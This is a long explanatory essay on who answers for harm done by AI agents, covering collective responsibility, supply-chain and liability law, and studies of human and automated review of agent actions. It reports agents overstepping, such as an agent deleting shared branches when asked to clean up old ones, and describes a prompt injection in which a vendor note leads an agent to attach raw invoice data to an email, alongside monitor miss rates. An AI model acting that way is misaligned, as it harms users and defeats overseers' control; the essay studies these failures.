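|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on the release itself | Refusal | Those who voted for it |
| Every condition needs all three officers | Refusal | All three officers |
| One officer decides each condition | Release, if A decides security, B legal and C evaluation | Each officer, for her own condition |
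| Chief executive decides after hearing the officers | Depends on the executive | The chief executive |

If the committee votes on the release itself, it blocks this one, but the minutes would show that it found all three conditions met and refused anyway. The provider could not then explain the refusal to its customers by pointing to any condition. List cites a general result that a democratic group deciding several logically connected questions cannot always follow the majority on each one and stay consistent.

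Assigning each condition to one officer gives every condition a named owner, but here it reproduces the original problem. Each officer passes her own condition and objects to one that belongs to a colleague. A company that assigns owners this way therefore also needs to let them object outside their own area.

Requiring unanimity removes the responsibility void for releases, because nothing goes out unless all three officers say that every condition is met. It also makes refusal easy, which is a drawback when the release is an urgent security fix.

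Braham and van Hees consider decisions with at least three possible outcomes, such as full release, release to selected customers and refusal. They prove that if no single person can force the outcome, the rule must either allow voids or sometimes *fragment* responsibility, so that the people responsible answer for different features of the outcome. Suppose the officers split three ways and the chair breaks the tie in favour of full release. An officer who voted for release to selected customers is responsible for the model being released, because she helped bring that about and could have voted for refusal, but she is not responsible for the lack of restrictions.

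The theorem shows that such cases can occur, but not how often. Braham and van Hees accept fragmentation as the lesser evil, and for a company this seems right, since a security officer and a lawyer should answer for different things. They reject giving one person all the power partly because they value democratic participation, which matters less in a company than in a parliament. Still, a chief executive whose board can reverse a release is not a dictator in the theorem's sense. A company that wants an independent check on its chief executive should expect some fragmentation.

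A provider can therefore design its committee to avoid this particular void, and the vote doesn't prove that only the company can be responsible. It does show that the company's decision may match nobody's opinion. An outsider would need the full voting record and a theory of tactical voting to divide the blame, while a customer can bring a claim against the company without either.

Voids can also arise without a vote. In another example from Braham and van Hees, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where, and they go to different places. Neither could have chosen a place more likely to be right. An engineer at the cloud company and one at its storage contractor could miss each other in the same way if each waits on a different emergency channel. Agreeing on the channel in advance would prevent this, but the two firms would have to plan for the problem together.

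### When several organisations produced the result

List's account fits a single company better than it fits the set of firms behind one AI agent's action. The cloud company, the contractor and the tool's owner have no shared committee and may never work together again, so as a group they are more like the pedestrians than like a company such as Townsend Thoresen.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that research on accountability focuses too much on single organisations. Many AI systems depend on a supply chain of firms connected by data flows. Each firm keeps control of the component it provides, and typically no one firm controls the whole chain. The chain can also differ from one use to the next. For example, a service that detects a face in a video might call a second firm's service to identify the person, which might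 call a third firm's service to raise an alarm. If there is no face, the last two firms are not involved.

Cobbe and colleagues identify two difficulties with making the deployer answer for everything. First, a firm may know little about others even one or two steps away, a limit they call the *accountability horizon*. If a facial recognition service performs poorly on some groups of people, every application built on it inherits the fault, and the service's customers may notice only when something goes wrong. Second, power is unequal, because a customer may depend on a large provider for its main product, while the provider can lose that customer without much harm. Smaller customers usually have to accept standard contracts, so the cloud company may be unable to demand the information it would need to prevent a deletion.

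*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on relationships between organisations in the supply chain as relatively underdeveloped. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives reasons why warnings don't reach the firm that uses a system. A supplier may keep a risk confidential or be unaware of it, and some risks appear only when several firms' components interact. The paper proposes allocating responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, without reducing the duties of the firm that uses the system.

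European data-protection law already divides responsibility in a similar way. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that several parties can be controllers for all or part of a chain of processing. Controllers are the parties mainly responsible in law for processing personal data. Someone still has to work out who controlled what. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the problem of many hands has led others to argue for strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, or enterprise liability, which makes a business pay for the harm it caused. Either would let the customer claim before the firms argue over which of them was responsible.

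### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists of law have a different reason for holding a firm liable. In the 1970s Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party will then take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. In the cloud company's case, that party is plausibly the deployer, which can delay deletions or withdraw a permission in an afternoon, while the customer can do little except keep its own backups.

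The argument gets harder when both the provider and the deployer can reduce the risk. Suppose 1,000 deployers use the same model, and each has a 10% chance a year of a mistaken deletion that costs its customers $500,000. The expected annual loss is $50,000 per deployer and $50 million in total. For $2,000 a year, a deployer can add a 48-hour delay before deletions, which prevents 90% of the loss. For $2 million a year, the provider can train the model to check more carefully before deleting anything, which halves any remaining loss.

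| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Provider only | $2 million | $25 million | $27 million |
| Deployers only | $2 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| Both | $4 million | $2.5 million | $6.5 million |

The total cost is lowest when the provider improves the model and deployers add the delay. If deployers bear all the losses, they add the delay, but the provider has no direct reason to improve the model, and the total stays at $7 million. If the provider bears all the losses, it improves the model, but deployers skip the delay to save their $2,000, and the total is $27 million unless the provider can make them add it.

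Splitting each loss equally doesn't solve the problem. Deployers would still add the delay, because it would save each of them far more than it costs. The provider's improvement would then cost it $2 million but reduce its share of the losses by only $1.25 million a year. If the deployers bore the whole loss, the improvement would save each of them $2,500, so they could jointly pay for it at $2,000 each. With 1,000 firms, though, many would wait for the others to pay.

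A court could get both precautions taken by holding each firm liable when it omits one that was worth its cost. The court would need to know what each precaution would have cost and how much it would have helped, but this information tends to be hard to get from a supply chain. If the court cannot get it, placing most of the loss on deployers gives the better result with these invented numbers. It would give a worse result if the dangerous behaviour came from the model and deployers had no cheap way to contain it.

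### What the law says now

Courts and legislatures have mostly refused to let firms blame their software, but they have not made firms liable for everything the software does. *AI acts like an employee* (Collard, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required him to apply before travelling. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and held the airline responsible.

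The tribunal decides small claims, its decisions don't bind courts, and the award was about C$812 with interest and fees. The airline also lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Another company might therefore defend itself by showing it had been careful, a defence that strict liability would not allow.

California has put part of the same idea into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the cloud company's customer sued there, neither the company nor the model's provider could use that defence. The customer would still have to prove its case, and the defendants could still dispute what caused the loss, whether they could have foreseen it, or how much of the fault belonged to someone else.

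The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further for consumers. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Makers of defective components can also be liable. If several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract.

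The directive covers the destruction of data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes, and only individuals can claim. Someone who lost family photographs to a defective storage service might have a claim under it. The cloud company's business customer would have to rely on its contract or on national law to claim for its database.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a firm's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement. Someone who blames a deployer for carelessness must therefore prove it under national rules.

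An American case has come closest to testing the responsibility of a model's developer. A 14-year-old boy in Florida took his own life after months of talking to an AI companion made by Character Technologies, and his mother sued both that company and Google in October 2024. An opinion piece in Observer describes two rulings that Judge Anne Conway made in May 2025, when she allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the content it produced. She also held that the defendants could owe users a duty of care, because the mother alleged that they had released the app and could foresee and reduce the harm.

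The claims against Google also went ahead. Google did not operate the chatbot, but the complaint alleged that it had contributed technology and support. The parties settled in January 2026, so the allegations never went to trial and no appeal court reviewed the rulings. Other courts may disagree that such an app is a product. The duty of care Conway described still closely fits the case for holding organisations responsible, because the duty follows from having created a risk and being able to change it.

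### What an indemnity changes

A provider and deployer can agree in advance how to divide the cost of a claim, using an indemnity, which is one firm's promise to reimburse another for certain losses or claims. Observer warns executives that a vendor's indemnity doesn't prevent a lawsuit and almost certainly limits what the vendor will pay. The indemnity also doesn't bind regulators or the deployer's customers, who never signed it.

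Suppose the deleted database costs the customer $500,000, and the model's provider has promised to indemnify the cloud company up to $60,000, the amount the company paid for the model last year. If the customer wins in full, the company pays $500,000 and recovers at most $60,000, so it loses at least $440,000. It may recover nothing if the indemnity covers only copyright claims, or if the company had switched off a safeguard that the provider required. It would recover nothing if the provider had gone bankrupt.

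The company's contract with the customer may matter more. If that contract validly limits the company's liability to $100,000, the customer bears $400,000 of the loss. The company pays $100,000 and recovers $60,000, so it loses $40,000, which is less than many firms would spend on reviewing their agents' permissions. A chain of valid contracts can leave most of the loss with the party that had the least control over the agents.

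An indemnity does not transfer the duty to explain what happened. The cloud company would still have to answer the customer's questions and, if the database held personal data, the regulator's. A contract can help by requiring the provider to keep records, report known faults and assist an investigation. These terms may be worth more to the company than a higher limit on the indemnity, since they could help it prevent another deletion. However, a small deployer may not be able to get them.

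### Whether a fine changes anyone's decisions

The main objection to relying on the organisation is that people make its decisions, and those people may not bear the consequences of its mistakes. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, while the executive who rushed the release may have collected a bonus and left. Even executives who stay may treat a fine as one cost among others. If delaying a release would cost $30 million and releasing now carries a 10% chance of a $100 million fine, the expected fine is $10 million, so the company saves $20 million on average by releasing now.

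Supporters reply that a company that expects to pay has good reason to assign duties internally. It can work out who should control deletions more easily than a court can, and it can change that person's authority, budget or bonus before anything goes wrong. The law can then hold the company responsible for the result and let it choose the method. The piece in Observer recommends a named owner for every deployed system. Some regulators also place duties on executives personally, though naming individuals risks creating scapegoats.

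This reply is persuasive for harms that happen often enough, and cost enough, to show up in a company's accounts. Air Canada is unlikely to reorganise its customer service over C$812, but thousands of similar claims might persuade it to. The reply is weaker for a rare disaster, because a company cannot pay more than it has and so has little financial reason to worry about the part of a loss that exceeds its assets. List notes that penalties for companies can include restrictions or bans on operating, which a company cannot budget for, but these also come after the harm.

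A company's staff can be held responsible as well as the company itself. On List's account, individuals can be responsible if they knowingly and voluntarily carried out the company's decisions, authorised them or designed its procedures, though their shares of responsibility need not add up to the company's. The head of infrastructure could therefore be held responsible for carelessly granting a permission while the company compensates the customer in full.

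Liability can also discourage companies from keeping the records that an investigation needs. Observer's piece points out that when an automated chain fails, each company has reason to blame the next, and a record that traces a hand-over also shows who was at fault. A company might reasonably prefer not to have one. The Product Liability Directive partly counters this by requiring courts to presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, though the defendant can rebut the presumption. The directive doesn't give the cloud company's business customer this help, so the customer would do well to have its contract require a record of every deletion.

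## Can reviewers judge what they approve?

Suppose the customer's contract did require a record of every deletion, and the record shows that an engineer approved this one at 3:04. The customer still can't tell whether she understood what she was approving. The four views of responsibility disagree about how often reviewers do. Those who want a person to approve each consequential action assume that she can usually tell a dangerous request from a safe one. If she can't, she is responsible in name only, because she lacks the knowledge and control that fair blame requires. Supporters of a named owner expect this to be common, and would rather question the manager who decided what her screen would show. Signed grants have the same weakness, since the head of infrastructure can sign one without understanding it. The company's liability to its customer doesn't depend on whether the engineer understood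 the request, but the company still needs to know whether the reviews it pays for prevent anything.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm, because an official's presence makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it. Later experiments with doctors, recruiters and people supervising AI agents mostly support his doubts about unaided reviewers, although some kinds of help do seem to work.

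### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that it leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. An engineer makes an error of commission when she follows bad advice against the evidence, for example by approving the deletion although her screen shows customers using the volume that evening. She makes an error of omission if she only watches a dashboard and does nothing because no alarm sounds.

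Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). On that account, an agent that is right 99 times in 100 may be harder to supervise than one that is often wrong, because checking it rarely turns up an error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. The engineer can check a corrected spelling at a glance, but finding out who depends on volume 7f3a might take her twenty minutes, so she is most likely to defer on the requests that most need her review.

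Skill can fade along with attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) warns that people who keep accepting an agent's work without evaluating it learn less and become less prepared to catch subtle errors. An engineer who repairs storage by hand knows which volumes matter, but after two years of approving an agent's repairs, she may no longer know. The paper's preliminary study of 12 users found that they often didn't notice their own lapses in oversight. That makes it hard to know how much to trust the 47.7% of software practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) who believed that they read permission requests carefully.

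### Doctors who received wrong advice

The best experiments on this question come from medicine, because researchers there can plant an error and see who catches it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong.

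A trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 tested language models in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

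That average covers all six cases. If the errors did no damage in the other three, the loss on the faulty cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the bad advice.

All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The EU AI Act asks that human overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and these doctors had more preparation for that than most overseers will get. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat. It also had no group without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice but not with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice made an accurate decision about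 ten times as likely, while incorrect advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved alone.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports results that look more favorable but are compatible with those of the other trials. Across 5,264 observations, pathologists using AI corrected a wrong diagnosis in 9.1% and lost accuracy in only 0.6%, a ratio of about 15 to 1. These figures depend mainly on how often the AI was right, whereas tests with planted errors show what people do when it is wrong. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs figures like these. The cloud company pays its engineer to catch the agent's mistakes, so it needs results from tests with planted errors.

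### Recruiters who ignored the advice

Reviewers can also fail by overriding a machine that is right. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment on this that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In summer 2023, they asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a trust game. Each professional earned money based on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

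A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had. Participants followed the two AIs at similarly low rates. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice.

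The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals working alone favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because people overrode the advice partly to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

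A company can't fix its reviews just by telling people to be more sceptical, because these reviewers were sceptical and still let discrimination through. The stakes were a few euros and the applicants were strangers in a game, which may have encouraged people to follow their tastes. Reviewers do catch errors in other settings. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions people who took over from autonomous cars in time and child-welfare experts in the UK who corrected bad algorithmic advice. It also reports its writers' own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

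### What a 97% approval rate shows

The best-known figures on agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many users approve requests by reflex.

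They may well do so, but the approval rate can't establish it, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Let b be the share of requests that are bad, d the share of bad requests that a reviewer catches, and f the share of good requests she rejects. Her approval rate is

1 − b × d − (1 − b) × f.

Suppose 1% of requests are bad. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of them and rejects about 2.1% of the good ones approves 97% overall. Someone who reads nothing and rejects 3% at random also approves 97%, but catches only 3% of the bad requests. To tell these two reviewers apart, the company has to know which requests were bad, and the simplest way is to plant some. It also has to count the good requests each reviewer rejects, since someone who rejects everything would catch every planted bad request.

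Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

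The testers would have added very little as a second check on the model. They caught only 6 commands that the model missed, which would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Reviewers could still be worth paying for where there is no other check. In the earlier example, where a review cost $5 and 1% of actions were wrong, a reviewer who caught 60% of errors was worth paying for if an error would cost more than $833. That threshold rises to about $3,700 if she catches 13.6% of errors, and to $10,000 if she catches 5%. Losing a customer's database would cost more than that. But it would be hard to blame an engineer for missing an error that 19 in 20 people miss after a long session.

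Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its product, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the study. The testers weren't working in their own code and had nothing at risk. A developer whose own production database is at risk might read more carefully, but might also be more rushed. The model isn't a perfect substitute for human reviewers either. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it let 17% through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

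Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved actions manually, and in 2.4% of those that used auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

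As developers gain experience with the agent, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. According to a jc-aiwiki summary of Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, new users let everything through automatically in 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* says they interrupt when something seems unusual. These users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), points out that part of the change may only reflect people adjusting the default setting to their taste. An interruption rate also has the same defect as an approval rate, since nobody knows how many interruptions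 the agent's behaviour called for.

### Security analysts who asked for explanations

Only about 4% of the queries that analysts at one security operations centre sent to GPT-4 asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. People sometimes cite this figure as evidence that professionals keep control of their decisions. It comes from *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), a study by the security firm eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. From May 2023 to March 2024, 45 eSentire analysts, who investigate possible cyberattacks, sent 3,090 usable queries to GPT-4. They mostly asked it to explain commands (31%) or to write and edit text (22%). Singh and colleagues conclude that the analysts wanted evidence and kept the decision for themselves.

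The 4% figure shows that these analysts seldom explicitly asked the model to decide, but it doesn't measure how much the answers influenced them. When an analyst asked what a command did, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour, described the risks and recommended what to do next, so an analyst could adopt its judgement without having asked for it. To measure that influence, the researchers would have needed to know what each analyst thought beforehand, what she decided afterwards and whether she was right. They had no measure of accuracy and didn't systematically code the model's answers.

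The analysts had also volunteered, most made little use of the tool, and one sent about 600 of the queries. GPT-4 often lacked the information to give a verdict, because it could not see the company's internal systems and the analysts could not give it confidential data. The analysts were also using it to help with investigations they were already running, whereas an engineer who wakes to find an agent's proposal to approve or reject starts from the agent's conclusion, as the radiologists did.

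### When every step looks harmless

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a harmful action if the request doesn't show the danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A malicious note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is unremarkable. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

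The cloud company could lose its database the same way. At 2:50 the engineer lets an agent label volumes with little activity as "unused", a label anyone could remove. At 3:04 another agent deletes every volume with that label, under a rule that a colleague approved last spring. Both approvals were reasonable given what each person saw. Most of the responsibility belongs to whoever let an easily changed label trigger an irreversible deletion.

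Approving a whole task at once has the opposite problem, because the person doesn't know which actions it will involve. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only the copies on his own machine, and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. The model behind auto mode makes a related mistake. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

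Hossain and colleagues tested whether reviewers do better when they can see the history. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen, 20 to each. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
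| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version puts the user's original restriction at the top and states the combined effect in plain words, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It doesn't tell the reviewer whether that is allowed. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which also more than doubled the time they took. The gain from organising that information is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with this version than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Where the violation depended on a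 connection across several steps, both versions led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

For the screen to work outside an experiment, software has to find the consequence first. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built records which files an agent used to make each new one, and assumes the new file may contain anything from its sources. It classes each action as allowed, a violation or unknown, so missing evidence doesn't count as safe. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions itself, the share of one agent's unsafe actions that took effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. If the monitor misses a violation and a person has the final say, she sees a reassuring summary that shows no violation.

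### What makes reviewers better

The fall from 17% to 5% over a session in Anthropic's study suggests that sending people fewer, more serious requests should help. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they don't approve everything by reflex. However, many of the rejected plans may have been safe but not what the user wanted.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some were asked to review every action. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked 20.1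 percentage points less of the agent's overreach (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1).

The people who set rules mostly put the decision off by choosing "ask", which they did for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group. At four rules each, the group had 35 members and faced 245 unwanted actions, so about 60% went ahead. The reported gap implies about 40% for people who were asked to approve every action. Yan compared whole designs, so the smaller number of requests may not have caused the difference. But a company that cuts the number of requests shouldn't assume that its engineers will read the remaining ones more carefully.

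Showing reviewers better evidence on the screen has more support, as Hossain and colleagues' results show. Explanations are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 participants found errors in an agent's work faster with a redesigned display (Hedges' g of −0.65, a medium-sized effect), but Hossain and colleagues note that the display also made people more confident when they were wrong.

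A warning about the particular case has worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is roughly half the loss in the Pakistani trial, although the two trials used different models and their scores may not be comparable. The traffic light is also automated, so if all three models overlooked the same customer's database, it would be green and the engineer would have one more reason to approve.

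Some designers would have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Before seeing the agent's recommendation, for example, the engineer might have to state whether anyone is using volume 7f3a. Singh and colleagues note that delaying the AI's output can reduce over-reliance but may lead people to rely on it too little. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors used AI either as a first opinion or as a second one. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, though neither did better than the AI alone. This suggests that AI can help doctors even when they see its opinion before forming their own.

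The remaining proposal is to plant errors routinely in real work. The experiments on doctors and testers planted errors only to measure reviewers, so they don't show whether people stay alert when they know some requests are fake. Planting errors would at least let the company measure what share its reviewers catch. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance, which planted errors would supply. For example, the company could send an engineer a request to delete a dummy volume, make sure the command can't run, and tell her afterwards whether she caught the error.

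The company would need many planted requests before judging any one reviewer. If an engineer catches 6 out of 10, her true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%, so the company could estimate the team's rate long before it could estimate hers. It should also plant whole sequences, such as a harmless-looking relabelling followed by a deletion, because a reviewer who spots every obviously dangerous command may still approve the relabelling.

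## What does assignment cost as the system grows?

If the cloud company requires a person to approve each consequential action, every agent it adds makes more work for reviewers. Planting dangerous requests to test those reviewers gives them even more to read when they may already be struggling to keep up. A named owner, a signed record of delegation or a liability rule takes little more effort to maintain for the thousandth agent than for the tenth. But these designs are worthwhile only if someone can still answer for the agents when people see very little of what they do.

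### Staffing the approval desk

The number of reviewers who must be on duty at any moment is

agents × requests per hour × minutes per review ÷ (60 × share of time spent reviewing).

Suppose each of the company's 1,000 agents asks for approval once every two hours, a review takes 4 minutes, and reviewers spend 80% of their shift on reviews. The company then needs 1,000 × 0.5 × 4 ÷ (60 × 0.8), or about 42 reviewers on duty at once. Keeping one reviewer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.8 people working 35 hours each, so round-the-clock cover takes about 200 staff, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. At the $5 a review assumed earlier, the reviews cost about $22 million a year.

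With 30,000 agents, roughly the number Anthropic reportedly had on its main internal platform in September 2026, the same calculation gives 1,250 reviewers at once and 6,000 staff. The other inputs are assumptions, and changing them changes the answer a lot. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with the best screen took a median of 33 seconds but approved 24% of the unsafe requests. At that speed, the cloud company would need only 6 reviewers at once. If every review took the twenty minutes an engineer might need to find out who depends on a storage volume, it would need 208 reviewers at once. The rate of requests matters just as much. At 50 consequential actions per agent in an eight-hour night, the figure used earlier for the named owner, even 4-minute reviews would require about 520 reviewers at once.

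The assumption that people can review for 80% of a shift looks optimistic. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. The median developer reported reviewing for 6 to 10 hours a week, compared with the 28 hours that make up 80% of a 35-hour week. At 6 to 10 hours each, the cloud company would need between 560 and 930 engineers to do the reviewing. These developers had other work to do, so their hours don't show how much a full-time reviewer could manage. But 56% of those asked said code review drained them more than it did before AI-assisted coding, while 24% disagreed.

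### Why busy reviewers are slow

The company could save wages by keeping its reviewers busier, but its agents would wait longer. Suppose requests arrive at random, each reviewer has her own queue, and the length of a review varies randomly around an average of 4 minutes. The average time from request to answer is then

average review time ÷ (1 − share of time spent reviewing).

That is 4 ÷ 0.2, or 20 minutes, at 80% and 4 ÷ 0.05, or 80 minutes, at 95%. Requests sometimes arrive in bunches, and a reviewer needs spare time to clear the backlog. At 80% she has 12 spare minutes an hour, but at 95% she has only 3, so one busy half-hour can delay requests for the rest of her shift.

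Going from 80% to 95% would reduce the staff needed from 200 to about 168, but it would raise the number of agents waiting for an answer at any moment from about 170 to about 670. In practice the queue would be a little shorter because suspended agents send no new requests, but they also do no work while they wait.

A shared queue removes most of this delay. If any of the 42 reviewers can take the next request, the average wait falls to a few seconds, and with 35 reviewers it is still under two minutes. However, each reviewer must then be able to judge requests from any part of the company. If working on unfamiliar systems raised the average review time from 4 minutes to 6, the company would need about 63 reviewers at once instead of 42.

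### What one company gave up

A mid-sized software firm faced a similar choice when AI tools increased the amount of code its engineers produced. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

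By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the number in early 2025. Across the company, the volume had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The review that changes received also altered:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
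| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, roughly 2.4 times as many if these shares apply to the same dates as the volumes. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

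The company also accepted some delay. Among changes that received a human review with comments, the slowest tenth had taken at least about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all changes together, the figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell, which He and colleagues attribute to the company sending fewer changes through careful review.

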